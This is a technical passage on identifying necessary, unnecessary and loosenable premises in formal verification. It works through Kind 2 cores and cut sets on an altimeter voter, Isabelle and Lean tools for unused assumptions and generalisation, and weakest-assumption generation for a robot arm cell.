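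The average distance was 0.026, so the cores were usually almost identical. The largest was 0.878, so two runs on the same model agreed on only about one element in eight. Core size hardly varied. On the 304 models that both PDR and k-induction could prove, the combined cores had between 4,744 and 4,760 elements for each solver.

Most models could have more than one minimal core despite the low average, because different tools may tend to find the same one. The number of minimal cores matters for certification because standards for safety-critical software usually require a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the parts of the design that satisfy it. A tool can fill in this table from a core, but a model with two minimal cores has two equally correct tables.

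### Three altimeters and fourteen assumptions

Kind 2, a model checker for Lustre from the University of Iowa, can also report MUST sets, all minimal cores and all cut sets. In *Merit and Blame Assignment with Kind 2*, Larraz, Laurent and Tinelli demonstrate these features on an earlier version of the aircraft model in which one faulty altimeter could defeat a triplex voter. The safety property R1 is that the aircraft never rises above a threshold altitude TH. UB limits how far the altitude can change in one step, and ERR limits the error of a working altimeter.

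| Name | Assumption |
|---|---|
| C1, C2, C3 | TH > 0, UB > 0, ERR ≥ 0 |
| S1, S2, S3 | Altimeter 1, 2 or 3 reads within ERR of the true altitude |
| L1 | If the voted altitude is above TH − (UB + ERR), the controller points the nose down |
| E1 | The altitude starts at 0 |
| E2 | The altitude is never negative |
| E3 | With the nose down, the altitude does not rise |
| E4 | With the nose down, it falls by at most UB |
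| E5 | With the nose up, it does not fall |
| E6 | With the nose up, it rises by at most UB |
| E7 | With the nose level, it stays the same |

R1 is inductive, and the proof is short enough to do by hand. At the start the altitude is 0 (E1), which is below TH (C1). Now suppose the altitude is at most TH before some step. By S1 to S3, all three readings are within ERR of the altitude, so the average of any two is too.

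If the altitude is above TH − UB, the voted altitude is above TH − UB − ERR. The controller then points the nose down (L1) and the aircraft does not rise (E3). If the altitude is at or below TH − UB, the aircraft rises by at most UB with the nose up (E6) and does not rise otherwise (E3, E7), so it ends at or below TH.

This proof uses nine assumptions: C1, S1, S2, S3, L1, E1, E3, E6 and E7. Kind 2's quick core contains the same nine. A quick core may not be minimal, so Larraz and colleagues next computed a minimal core and got the same set. Another minimal core could still exist, so they also computed the MUST set, which was the same nine again. Every minimal core contains the whole MUST set. Since these nine assumptions are enough to prove R1, they are the only minimal core, and the remaining five assumptions are irrelevant to R1.

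Finding S1, S2 and S3 in the MUST set shows that the redundancy is useless. The proof alone had succeeded without any warning, so it would have given an engineer no reason to doubt the design.

### How one bad altimeter breaks the limit

The effect of removing a part is obvious for six of the nine. Without C1, the threshold could be below the starting altitude; without E1, the aircraft could start too high; and without L1, the controller could keep the nose up indefinitely. Without E3, the aircraft could climb with its nose down; without E6, it could climb any distance in one step; and without E7, it could climb with its nose level.

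To see the effect of a sensor assumption, let TH be 1,004 m, UB 5 m and ERR 10 m, so the controller has to act when the voted altitude is above 989 m. Suppose all three altimeters read 10 m low, which S1 to S3 allow. The aircraft can climb 5 m per step until it reaches 1,000 m, because at 995 m the voted altitude is only 985 m.

At 1,000 m the third altimeter fails as in the earlier example. The readings are 1,010 m, 990 m and 971 m, so the voted altitude is 980.5 m. This is below 989 m, so the controller may keep the nose up, and the aircraft climbs to 1,005 m.

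A larger error would have done no harm here. If the third altimeter had read 0, the voter would have averaged 1,010 and 990 and got the altitude exactly right. The dangerous errors are those small enough to leave the faulty reading close to a working one.

When one altimeter is faulty, the voted altitude is at most 2·ERR below the true one. Two working readings differ by at most 2·ERR, so the closest pair is at most that far apart. If the faulty reading is in that pair, it is at most 2·ERR below the working reading, so their average is at most ERR below the working reading. The working reading may be up to ERR too low, which gives the total of 2·ERR.

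This is why doubling the error term in L1 repairs the design. The controller now acts above TH − (UB + 2·ERR), which is 979 m, so the voted altitude of 980.5 m makes it point the nose down. However, it sometimes turns the aircraft down 10 m sooner than before.

### Checking the cores against the cut sets

For the repaired model, Kind 2 finds three minimal cores. Each contains C1, L1, E1, E3, E6 and E7, plus two of the three sensor assumptions. It also finds nine minimal cut sets: each of those six assumptions alone, and the pairs {S1, S2}, {S1, S3} and {S2, S3}.

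Each list consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, so a reader can check them against each other. A minimal core must contain all six single assumptions and at least one member of every pair. One sensor assumption is not enough to cover every pair, since S1, for example, is not in {S2, S3}, but any two are enough. There are therefore exactly three minimal cores, each with eight members.

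Larraz and colleagues write that a change to a MAY element will not affect the property. This is true for one element at a time, but not for two. If S1 and S2 both fail, the two faulty altimeters can both report an altitude of 0, and the voter will accept that value.

### Irrelevant assumptions that still matter

C3, which requires ERR to be non-negative, is in none of the cores because the sensor assumptions already imply it. S1 bounds the absolute difference between a reading and the true altitude by ERR, and an absolute value cannot be negative, so ERR must be at least 0. S2 and S3 imply the same, and every sufficient set contains at least two of these three assumptions. Deleting C3 therefore changes nothing, and ERR is still non-negative in every case the proof covers.

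C2, which requires UB to be positive, is irrelevant for a different reason. The hand proof works for any UB, even a negative one. But if UB is negative and the nose is up, E5 requires the altitude not to fall and E6 requires it to fall, so no environment can satisfy both. C2 excludes this case. If an engineer deleted C2 as unnecessary, the guarantee would also cover some impossible aircraft.

Conflicts like this can arise whenever a model describes a component only by its contract, as this one does for the controller and the environment. *Beyond model checking of idealized Lustre in Kind 2* (Larraz, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a check for them. A contract is realizable if some component could meet its guarantees for every input that its assumptions allow. When a contract fails this check, Kind 2 shows a run that leads to a state with no permitted next step. By that definition,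 the environment's contract is unrealizable on its own, because C2 belongs to the contract of the whole system.

The remaining irrelevant assumptions, E2, E4 and E5, limit how low or how fast the aircraft can descend. R1 does not depend on them, but they could be MUST for a property about minimum altitude, so an engineer should compare the cores of all the properties before deleting anything.

### Searching for every core and every cut set

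Kind 2 finds all minimal cores by exploring subsets of model elements much as MARCO does, except that it may have to run the model checker to test a subset. It first finds the cut sets with one element, which together make up the MUST set. If the MUST set is sufficient, as in the first altimeter model, the search is over.

A tool can find cut sets by giving each possible fault a flag and letting the fault occur only when its flag is on. Larraz and Tinelli find a smallest cut set by limiting how many flags may be on. They start by allowing all the flags to be on, then lower the limit by one each time the checker finds a violation, until it proves the property.

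If the only possible faults are in the three altimeters, the checker finds violations in the original design when it allows up to three, two or one faults, and proves the design safe when it allows none. The smallest cut set therefore has one member. For the repaired design, the search stops at a limit of one fault, where the checker proves safety, so the smallest cut set has two members. The search starts with the highest limit because finding a violation usually takes less computation than proving that there is none.

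Larraz and Tinelli's faster method, which only searches runs of the same length as the first violation, found a minimum cut set on 434 of the 436 benchmarks where both methods found a cut set. On the other two, its cut set was one element too large. But the benchmarks were not designed to tolerate faults, and in most of them almost any single fault violated the property. The faster method has not yet been tested on many systems whose cut sets are hard to find.

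A flag allows the faulty behaviour at every step but does not force it. Turning on more flags can therefore only add possible runs, so the monotonicity that all these methods rely on holds automatically.

The results depend on what a faulty part can do. In these benchmarks it could return any value of the right type, which corresponds to deleting the assumption. If engineers know that an altimeter fails only by reading 0, they can model that behaviour instead, and some cut sets may disappear.

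### From cut sets to fault trees

Safety engineers often present this information as a fault tree, a diagram with an accident at the top and logical gates that connect it to basic faults. A list of minimal cut sets converts directly into a two-level tree, in which the accident happens if any cut set occurs, and a cut set occurs if all its members do. For the repaired aircraft, the top gate joins six single failures and three pairs of altimeter failures.

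Cut sets also give a rough estimate of how likely the system is to lose its guarantee. Suppose each altimeter independently violates its error limit on one flight in 1,000. The original design loses its guarantee if any one altimeter does this, which happens on about 3 flights in 1,000. The repaired design loses it only if at least two do, which happens on about 3 flights in a million.

By this measure the original design was worse than a single altimeter with no voter, which would lose the guarantee on 1 flight in 1,000. A flight can lose the guarantee without having an accident, though, and the voter does protect against an altimeter that suddenly reads 0. The estimate also assumes that the altimeters fail independently, but three of the same make could fail together.

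A two-level tree does not show how a fault spreads from one component to another, and computing one for a large system all at once takes a lot of computation. *Composition of Fault Forests* (2021), by Stewart, Whalen and colleagues, presents a method that derives the cut sets of each layer of a system's architecture separately, from minimal cores, and then combines the results. Larraz and Tinelli point out that this approach cannot produce a single cut set without first computing all of them. A safety toolset documented by NASA lets engineers limit the list of cut sets by probability or by a maximum number of faults per set.

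### What Kind 2 reports by default

Kind 2's default settings provide less than the altimeter example suggests. According to the manual for version 3.0.0, the default core is approximate, so it may contain unnecessary elements. The default cut set is the smallest for runs of one particular length, as in Larraz and Tinelli's fast method. The MUST set, the full list of minimal cores and the full list of cut sets are separate options.

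The cut-set analysis also considers only assumptions that the user has marked with the keyword `weakly`, unless the user selects another category. Kind 2 treats all other assumptions as always true. The same marking can be used for cores, and one of the manual's examples shows how it can mislead.

In that example, a component takes two numbers, u and v, and returns a number r. Its contract guarantees that r is at least 0, never decreases, is at least u and is at least v. The model uses the component twice, with the inputs x and y in either order, and the property to prove is that both results are at least x and at least y. When all four guarantees are considered, the core contains only the guarantees that r is at least u and that r is at least v.

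If the user marks only "r is at least 0" and "r is at least u", Kind 2 returns a core with one element, "r is at least u". The guarantee that r is at least v is still necessary, but it does not appear in the core because the user did not mark it.

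## Removing or weakening a premise and searching for a counterexample

A solver or model checker can often determine whether a guarantee holds without a premise, because it returns either a proof or a countermodel. For most theorems in a proof assistant, no program can do that reliably. To find out whether such a theorem needs a premise, someone has to delete the premise and search for both a new proof and a countermodel.

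A proof that doesn't use the premise shows that it was unnecessary, and a countermodel shows that the remaining premises are insufficient. If neither search succeeds, the question stays open, because the proof may be hard to find or every countermodel may be too large for the search to reach.

When the full list of premises is sufficient, every countermodel found after deleting a premise violates that premise, so the search can add the premise's negation without missing any countermodels. In the braking example, after deleting P3 (deceleration at least 5 m/s²), the search only needs to cover vehicles that decelerate at less than 5 m/s². After deleting P1 (speed at most 10 m/s), it only needs to cover speeds above 10 m/s, and P5 (speed at most 8 m/s) rules these out. The remaining premises therefore imply P1, and the search ends without a countermodel.

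### The parallel postulate

The best-known case comes from geometry. Given Euclid's other postulates, his fifth is equivalent to the statement that exactly one line through any point off a given line never meets that line. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove the fifth postulate from the others, which would have made it an unnecessary premise. Around 1830, Bolyai and Lobachevsky independently developed a geometry with more than one such parallel and found no contradiction. This suggested that the fifth postulate doesn't follow from the others, but a contradiction could still have turned up later.

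In 1868 Beltrami used countermodels to show that the parallel postulate doesn't follow from Euclid's other postulates. In one of them, space is the inside of a circle, "lines" are its chords, and distance is defined so that the edge is infinitely far from every point inside. The other postulates hold, but through a point off a chord there are many chords that never meet it. Since the model is built from Euclidean objects, the new geometry is consistent if Euclid's is.

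The theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to exactly 180 degrees needs the postulate, because they add up to less than 180 in Beltrami's model. Euclid proved his first 28 propositions without it, including the one that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles.

Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman started in the 1970s, studies which axioms ordinary theorems need. A researcher starts with a weak base system, which guarantees the existence of little more than the sets whose members a computer program can decide. The researcher adds an axiom A and proves a theorem T, then replaces A with T and tries to prove A. If both proofs succeed, any premises that imply T in the base system also imply A, so nothing weaker than A would have been enough. For example, the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence is equivalent in this sense to an axiom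 about which sets of whole numbers exist. The method needs no countermodel, but its results are relative to the base system, whose own axioms it does not test.

### Testing a library with Quickcheck

Isabelle has a command, `find_unused_assms`, that goes through every theorem in a file and looks for premises it might do without. It relies on Quickcheck, a tool that searches for counterexamples by trying particular values. Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow, in *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL*, explain that Quickcheck gets its speed from compiling the formula into a program. Bulwahn's source file, *HOL/Tools/Quickcheck/find_unused_assms.ML* (2016), contains the exact procedure:

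1. Take a theorem with at least one premise.
2. Delete one premise and run Quickcheck on what is left. If Quickcheck finds no counterexample, the premise becomes a candidate. Repeat for each premise.
3. Add one more candidate to each set that has passed so far, and test the larger sets. Continue until no larger set passes.
4. Report each set that passed, unless a larger set that also passed contains it.

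Suppose Quickcheck always found a counterexample when one existed. On the braking example, it would find none after removing P1, P5 or P6 alone, or after removing the pair {P1, P6} or {P5, P6}. It would find one after removing {P1, P5}, which is a minimal cut set. After ten tests, the command would report "unnecessary assumption(s) 1 and 6 or 5 and 6". Removing either pair leaves one of the two minimal sufficient sets.

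Real searches are less thorough, and the command never looks for a new proof. Isabelle's manual therefore calls its findings "potentially superfluous assumptions". Suppose Quickcheck tried only whole numbers up to 10. No test would satisfy P4, which requires a sensor range of at least 30 m, so no test could refute any version of the theorem that keeps P4. The command would report P1, P2, P3, P5 and P6 as jointly unnecessary. This is the vacuity problem again. Quickcheck has an option that reports how many tests satisfied the premises.

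A premise that the command doesn't report may also be unnecessary. If Quickcheck stops with an error on some version of a theorem, the command treats that version as if it had a counterexample.

### Searching for finite models

Quickcheck can only test formulas that a program can evaluate, which excludes many statements about all numbers or all functions. *Nitpick* (Blanchette and Nipkow, 2010) presents a tool without this restriction. Like the Alloy Analyzer, Nitpick uses the Kodkod engine to turn the negated claim into a Boolean formula within a fixed scope. If the solver finds no counterexample, Nitpick tries other scopes.

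No finite scope can hold all the whole numbers, so Nitpick keeps those from 0 to some K − 1 and treats larger ones as unknown. If the claim fails for one of the numbers it kept, the counterexample is genuine. But Nitpick can never establish that a premise beginning "for every number n" is true, since one of the larger numbers might violate it. It therefore checks such a premise only up to K − 1 and labels any counterexample "potential".

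A search through finite models will never find a countermodel if every countermodel is infinite. For example, if a function from a finite set to itself never gives the same output twice, it must produce every member of the set. This is false without the premise that the set is finite, since the function that adds 1 to each whole number never repeats an output and never produces 0. The countermodels are all infinite because the claim holds for every finite set.

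Blanchette and Nipkow tested Nitpick on a security proof from which they had removed a premise. In the proof, program variables are either public or private, and there are rules for deciding that a command changes only private ones. The rule for two commands in a row should require this of both, but they dropped the requirement on the second. Nitpick found a program whose first command does nothing and whose second compares a public variable with itself and stores the result, "true", in that variable. Because only the second command changes a public variable, the counterexample points directly to the missing premise.

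In their other case, a model of hotel key cards, the flaw was in the design itself. A guest checks in but doesn't go to her room, a second guest checks in to the same room and waits, and the first guest checks in again. She opens the door with her old card and leaves a diamond inside, and the second guest's card then lets him in to take it. The theorem was that only the registered guest can be in a room that counts as safe. The theorem holds if a room becomes safe only when the guest enters with the latest card. Nitpick found the attack within seconds, but only after Blanchette and Nipkow limited the search to one room and two guests.

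To measure how often such searches succeed, they altered theorems at random, for instance by swapping arguments, and gave each tool ten seconds per formula. The vast majority of the altered theorems were false. The totals below count the genuine counterexamples they reported for 20 Isabelle theories.

| Tool | Genuine counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Nitpick | 2,166 |
| Refute, an earlier finite-model finder | 989 |
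| Quickcheck | 664, from the 1,127 formulas it could run |

The paper reports 3,200 formulas in total but also 200 per theory, which would make 4,000. On either count, Nitpick failed to find a genuine counterexample for more than 1,000 formulas, most of them false. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that a theorem holds without the deleted premise. The results also varied by subject. Nitpick refuted 163 of 200 altered theorems about functions but only 12 of 200 about ordinals, a kind of number that can be infinite.

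A counterexample is much stronger evidence, even against a proof. On a separate collection of test problems, Nitpick found counterexamples to five formulas that two automatic provers, TPS and LEO-II, had "proved". The counterexamples exposed three bugs in the provers.

### Counterexamples from language models

Language models can suggest countermodels that a systematic search would take too long to find. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a method that deletes a hypothesis from a theorem in Lean and looks for a counterexample to what remains. A fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen3 proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and a second model writes a Lean proof that it works. The fine-tuned system outperformed existing approaches by 14.2 to 24.4 percentage points, and it worked best when both models were fine-tuned.

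In one of the examples, the deleted hypothesis is that a certain variable is not 420. If the original theorem is true, any counterexample must set that variable to 420, so knowing which hypothesis was deleted gives away part of the answer. Deleting a speed limit or a bound on sensor error gives a much vaguer hint.

Since Lean checks the final proof, a bad suggestion from the model only wastes time. A better model finds more of the countermodels that exist, but if it finds none, it is still unknown whether the theorem needs the hypothesis.

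### What Lean's linter reports

Lean's unused-variable linter, which flagged two hypotheses for Kirov, runs on every command and reports local variables that nothing refers to, without searching for counterexamples (documented in *Unused variable Linter*). Deciding what counts as a reference is hard because a proof can consist of a single tactic that picks a fitting hypothesis without naming it. To avoid false alarms in such cases, the linter also examines the finished proof, and inside tactic blocks it may search every intermediate state for the variable, counting any mention as a use.

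A proof tactic can hide an unused hypothesis from the linter that checks for them. Gouëzel (2025), in *unused argument linter*, reported a lemma for Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, whose proof plainly never used a hypothesis about the size of a set J, yet the linter gave no warning. Other users traced this to `wlog`, a tactic for assuming something "without loss of generality", which had processed the hypothesis along with everything else. When Floris van Doorn replaced the opening lines of the proof with a plain split into two cases, the warning appeared.

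When a warning does appear, though, it is reliable. In the thread that Kirov started, Kyle Miller recalled learning from the linter that a long proof by cases never used the assumption that distinguished each case, so he could delete half of the proof. Isabelle's command, by contrast, can flag a premise that the existing proof does use, but somebody still has to prove the theorem without it.

### How far a premise can move

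Deleting P3 shows that the braking guarantee needs some minimum deceleration, but not that the minimum must be 5 m/s². We can find the lowest deceleration that works by loosening P3 gradually. If we keep P1 to P4, drop P5, and replace the 5 m/s² in P3 with a, the longest stopping distance is 10 + 50/a metres. This stays within the 30 m sensor range as long as a is at least 2.5 m/s². The table gives the corresponding limit for each premise, with the other three unchanged.

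| Premise | As written | Loosest value that still works |
|---|---|---|
| P1: speed | at most 10 m/s | at most about 13.0 m/s |
| P2: reaction time | at most 1 s | at most 2 s |
| P3: deceleration | at least 5 m/s² | at least 2.5 m/s² |
| P4: sensor range | at least 30 m | at least 20 m |

Deletion classes all four premises as MUST, but some can be loosened more than others. The reaction time can double, but the speed can rise by only 30%, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If P5 were added back to the list, P1 could be loosened without limit.

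For models too complicated for a formula, a tool can find each limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. This works because a looser premise allows every case that a stricter one allows, so a guarantee that fails at one value also fails at every looser value. For P3, if the guarantee holds at 5 m/s² and fails at 1 m/s², the tool tries 3, which works, then 2, which fails, then 2.5, which works, and continues until the range is small enough. Each failure comes with a countermodel. If the solver returns no answer for values near the limit, the final range may be wider.

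Each limit in the table holds only if the other values do not change. If the deceleration falls to 2.5 m/s² and the reaction time rises to 2 s, the vehicle travels 20 m before braking and 20 m while braking, or 40 m in total. The longest safe reaction time depends on the deceleration a. At 10 m/s, it is 3 − 5/a seconds, which is 1.75 s for a deceleration of 4 m/s². A team that gives each supplier the table's limit for its own component could end up with an unsafe vehicle even though every component meets its limit.

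The engineers can also loosen a premise in more than one way. They could replace P3 with "at least 5 m/s² above 8 m/s, and at least 1.5 m/s² at lower speeds". The guarantee still holds, since at 8 m/s the vehicle needs at most 8 + 21.3 = 29.3 m. This version excludes a vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s² from 10 m/s, which the plain limit of 2.5 m/s² allows. It also allows a vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² from 8 m/s, which the plain limit excludes. Neither version is weaker than the other, so the slack in a premise depends partly on how the engineers loosen it.

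### Weakening the premises of whole libraries

Mathematicians often weaken premises, for example by extending a theorem about fields to all rings. Proof assistants can automate some of this. In Lean, theorems often assume a typeclass, a named bundle of operations and laws such as "field" or "commutative group". Typeclasses form a hierarchy, so a tool can try to replace each assumed typeclass with a weaker one.

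*Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses* (Best, 2022) presents such a tool. One example is a lemma that (ab)⁻¹ equals a⁻¹b⁻¹, which assumed an ordered commutative group although the order plays no part. The tool traces how the finished proof uses the assumption and finds that its steps need only a group and a commutative semigroup (a set with an associative, commutative multiplication). Assuming both separately would introduce two multiplications with nothing to make them equal, so the tool looks for the weakest single class that supplies everything, which here is a commutative group. When there is no such conflict, the tool can split one assumption into several weaker ones.

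One run of the tool over Mathlib, which then had around 80,000 declarations, produced 2,877 results. Best warns that some are false positives or not particularly useful. A single run also misses some opportunities, because generalising one theorem may allow others that rely on it to be generalised too. The most common change, with 96 cases, replaced additive commutative groups with additive commutative monoids, which means those proofs never needed negatives.

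Best's tool looks only at the existing proof, and he notes that a proof can easily use stronger assumptions than the theorem needs. One could instead weaken the statement and rerun the original proof script, since automated steps may find a different proof. Best thought this far too slow for a large library. Tsyrklevich (2025, *Elab to generalize type classes for theorems*) nevertheless wrote a Lean 4 tool that retries theorems with weaker typeclasses, and had results for Mathlib within two weeks of proposing it. The same replacement was again the most common, with 80 cases. Terence Tao described a similar method in Kirov's thread. When somebody improved a constant in a newly proved theorem from 12 to 11, his group changed the number in their Lean proof and repaired the steps that failed. This took about a day, whereas the original Lean proof had taken three weeks.

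The Lean package *AutoGeneralization*, listed on Reservoir, proposes weaker typeclasses that Lean's kernel has checked. In one example, it starts with a theorem about comparing pairs in dictionary order that assumes a preorder (a reflexive, transitive relation). The package replaces the preorder with two relations, < and ≤, that need not satisfy any laws. This works because the theorem only unpacks a definition.

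### Generalising a number

A theorem can also contain a premise that nobody wrote as one. "The square root of 17 is irrational" has no hypotheses, but its proof relies on facts about 17. Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, in *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements*, present a Lean tactic that brings such facts into the open:

1. Replace each occurrence of the number in the proof with its own placeholder.
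2. Wherever the proof relies on a fact about the number, turn that fact into a hypothesis about the placeholder.
3. Find other numbers that depend on the original one, and replace them too.
4. Merge placeholders that must be equal for the proof to work.
5. Turn the remaining placeholders into variables, and have Lean check the result.

The proof that √17 is irrational uses only the fact that 17 is prime, so the tactic returns the theorem that the square root of every prime is irrational. Given a proof that √17 + 17 is irrational, it finds that the proof uses the two 17s differently, and concludes that √p + n is irrational for any prime p and any natural number n. It can also generalise operations. For example, it generalises a proof about adding integers to show that a common term can be cancelled in any system with an associative operation, a left identity and left inverses.

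Gandhi and colleagues call a tool a safe generaliser if it outputs a proof along with the theorem, and a risky generaliser if it proposes statements that may be false. Risky generalisers often come with a search for simple counterexamples. Gandhi and colleagues count many tools based on language models as risky, and by their definition `find_unused_assms` is risky too.

A correct generalisation may still be useless. A standard proof that √2 is irrational uses the fact that every odd number has the form 2r − 1. Generalising this proof naively gives a theorem about any n > 1 such that every non-multiple of n has the form nr − 1. The theorem is true, but only n = 2 meets this condition, so it covers no new cases.

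Which premises appear necessary also depends on the proof. Gandhi and colleagues note that √2 can be proved irrational in different ways. A proof based on 2 being prime generalises to all primes, while one that counts how often 2 occurs as a factor generalises to every number that is not a perfect square. The second condition is the weakest possible, because the square root of a perfect square is a whole number. A tool given only the first proof will list primality as a premise, and someone could wrongly conclude that √6 is rational because 6 is not prime.

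Calculation can hide a premise completely. We can prove that 2 × 3 is even by showing that twice any number is even, or by calculating that the answer is 6. The first proof generalises from 3 to any number, but the second leaves only the 6 in Lean's proof term, so the tactic has no 3 to replace.

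## Computing the weakest assumption about a component's environment

Best's tool and the Lean tactic that generalises numbers both loosen an existing premise. For a component with finitely many states, a program can compute the weakest assumption about its environment from scratch. This is the least restrictive assumption under which the component keeps its safety property, and engineers can compare it with the one in their design documents.

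### Triples and the two-component rule

An assume-guarantee triple, written ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, is the claim that whenever the component M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also satisfies the property P. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, give the simplest rule for proving a property of two components that run together:

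1. Show ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩: the first component keeps P as long as its environment satisfies A.
2. Show ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩: the second component satisfies A whatever surrounds it.
3. Conclude that M1 and M2 together satisfy P.

The rule is meant to save work by letting a model checker examine components separately, since two components with 1,000 states each can have up to a million joint states. If M1 and M2 together satisfy P, some assumption always makes steps 1 and 2 succeed, because M2 itself can serve as A. But using M2 as A saves no work, so a useful assumption has to be much smaller than M2.

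For a long time, engineers had to invent such assumptions themselves. In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that its success depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions of the components.

### Building the assumption for a robot arm

A robot arm works in a cell that a person can also enter. The arm waits for the signal "clear", moves, signals "stop" and repeats the cycle. The safety property is that nobody is in the cell between move and stop. The arm's environment consists of the person and the device that gives the clear signal. The environment takes part in the events clear, stop, enter and leave. Move is an internal step because the arm starts moving on its own, and the environment can neither observe nor prevent the start of the movement.

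In *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer present a construction that computes the weakest assumption in three steps:

1. Compose the component with the property. List every combination of component state and property state that can occur, and send every violation to a single error state.
2. Propagate the error backwards. If an internal step leads from some state to the error state, treat that state as an error too, and repeat until nothing changes.
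3. Make the result deterministic. Merge all the states that the component could be in after the same visible actions, and treat the merged state as an error if any of its members is one. Add a harmless "sink" state for visible actions that the component never takes part in, then delete the error state.

For the arm, step 1 gives five states besides the error state. The table omits entering when already inside and leaving when already outside, because they change nothing.

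| State | Visible actions | Internal step |
|---|---|---|
| Idle, empty | clear → cleared, empty; enter → idle, occupied | |
| Idle, occupied | clear → cleared, occupied; leave → idle, empty | |
| Cleared, empty | enter → cleared, occupied | move → moving, empty |
| Cleared, occupied | leave → cleared, empty | move → error |
| Moving, empty | stop → idle, empty; enter → error | |

Step 2 turns the state "cleared, occupied" into an error state, because the arm may move at any moment. Someone who enters after the clear signal might leave before the arm moves, but the environment cannot ensure this. Giving the clear signal while the cell is occupied and entering a cleared cell now both lead directly to the error state.

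Step 3 merges "cleared, empty" with "moving, empty", since the environment cannot tell them apart. The result is the weakest assumption, which has three states and the sink:

| State | clear | stop | enter | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idle, empty | go to 3 | sink | go to 2 | stay |
| 2. Idle, occupied | forbidden | sink | stay | go to 1 |
| 3. Cleared or moving | sink | go to 1 | forbidden | stay |

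In words, the device never gives clear while someone is inside, and nobody enters between clear and stop.

The construction can also end early. If no run reaches the error state in step 1, the property holds in every environment. If step 2 turns the initial state into an error, no environment can prevent a violation. This could happen when a program must avoid conflicting accesses to a shared variable but its own threads use the variable without locking it.

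Giannakopoulou and colleagues prove that an environment satisfies the generated assumption exactly when the combined system satisfies the property. If the combined system can reach a violation, the visible part of that run is a sequence the construction forbids, so the environment does not satisfy the assumption. Conversely, if the environment can carry out a forbidden sequence, the component has a matching run that ends in a violation. The two can happen together, so the combined system violates the property.

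The arm's weakest assumption turns a safety property about an invisible movement into rules for actions that the environment controls.

The weakest assumption also depends on which actions the environment can see. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, define it relative to a chosen interface. If the person cannot see or hear the stop signal, the weakest assumption forbids them from entering at any time after the first clear, since the arm might not have finished its first movement.

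Including too many actions in the interface is also a mistake. Components carry out a shared action together, so either one can block it. If engineers put `move` in the interface, the weakest assumption lets a person enter after `clear`, provided the arm does not move until the person leaves. A model of the environment can meet that condition by blocking `move`, but a person in a real cell cannot.

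### Gaps and excess in a written assumption

A designer might write the assumption "nobody enters while the arm moves". This is close to the safety property, but it misses a person who is already inside when the arm starts. Comparing a written assumption with the weakest one exposes two kinds of fault. A gap is behaviour that the written assumption allows even though it can lead to a violation. Excess is harmless behaviour that it forbids.

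| Written assumption | Example of a gap | Example of excess |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters while the arm moves | enter, clear | none |
| Nobody enters between clear and stop | enter, clear | none |
| People enter only before the first clear | enter, clear | clear, stop, enter |
| Nobody ever enters | none | enter, leave, clear |

The first assumption has a second gap, the sequence "clear, enter", in which the person enters just before the arm moves.

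Engineers need the weakest assumption to find excess in a written assumption W, but not to find gaps. To find gaps, they can test the triple ⟨W⟩ M ⟨P⟩ with a model checker, and any counterexample is a gap. To find excess, they run the model checker with the weakest assumption as the system and W as the property. Each counterexample is then a harmless behaviour that W forbids.

The comparison shows that the assumption in the last row, "nobody ever enters", is needed in some form but forbids far more than necessary. Deleting clauses from a contract, as Kind 2 does when it computes cores, would not reveal this excess. The assumption is a single clause and the guarantee fails without it, so this method would class it as MUST.

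Some excess needs no change. A clause may protect something else, such as a product that people must not touch. The comparison also reports "stop never comes before clear" as excess if the written assumption includes it, because the arm never sends stop first and that case leads to the sink in the weakest assumption. Engineers can ignore differences that involve the sink.

The weakest assumption also allows an environment that never gives the clear signal. The arm is then safe but does no work. Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggest checking whether the component can do anything useful under its weakest assumption. If it deadlocks, or if the environment must hold a lock forever, the component itself is faulty.

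They also propose using the assumption as a runtime monitor when nobody can verify the environment in advance. For the arm, a small program could track the three states by monitoring the door and the signals, and block a clear signal while someone is inside. But if somebody enters after the clear signal, its alarm may come too late because the arm may already be moving.

### Learning the assumption from guesses

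The construction returns nothing if it runs out of memory before it finishes. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) instead refine a series of guesses using L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite automaton for an unknown set of sequences. A "teacher", here a program that runs a model checker, answers the two kinds of question that L* relies on.

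A membership query checks whether the assumption should allow a particular sequence of visible actions. The teacher simulates the sequence on the component and answers yes unless the component can reach a violation. L* records the answers in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each continuation. Rows with the same answers become one state of the candidate assumption.

Once the table is complete enough, L* proposes a candidate A, and the teacher checks it as follows:

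1. Check ⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨P⟩. If it fails, A is too weak, and the counterexample goes back to L*.
2. Otherwise check ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩. If it holds, the two-component rule proves the property and the search ends.
3. If it fails, simulate the counterexample on M1. If M1 can violate the property in that run, the system has a real fault. If not, A was too strong, and the counterexample goes back to L*.

For the robot arm, the search goes like this:

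| Candidate | What it forbids | Result of checking it on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing, since no single action causes a violation | fails on "enter, clear" |
| 2 | clear while someone is inside | fails on "clear, enter" |
| 3 | also entering between clear and stop | holds |

Suppose M2 is an interlock that gives clear only when the cell is empty and then locks the door until stop. M2 satisfies the third candidate, so the search ends.

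The third candidate has no sink, so it is stronger than the weakest assumption. For example, it forbids the sequence "stop, enter, clear", which is harmless because the arm never sends stop before it has moved. If the environment model contained that sequence, step 2 would fail and step 3 would find no violation, so L* would have to weaken the candidate.

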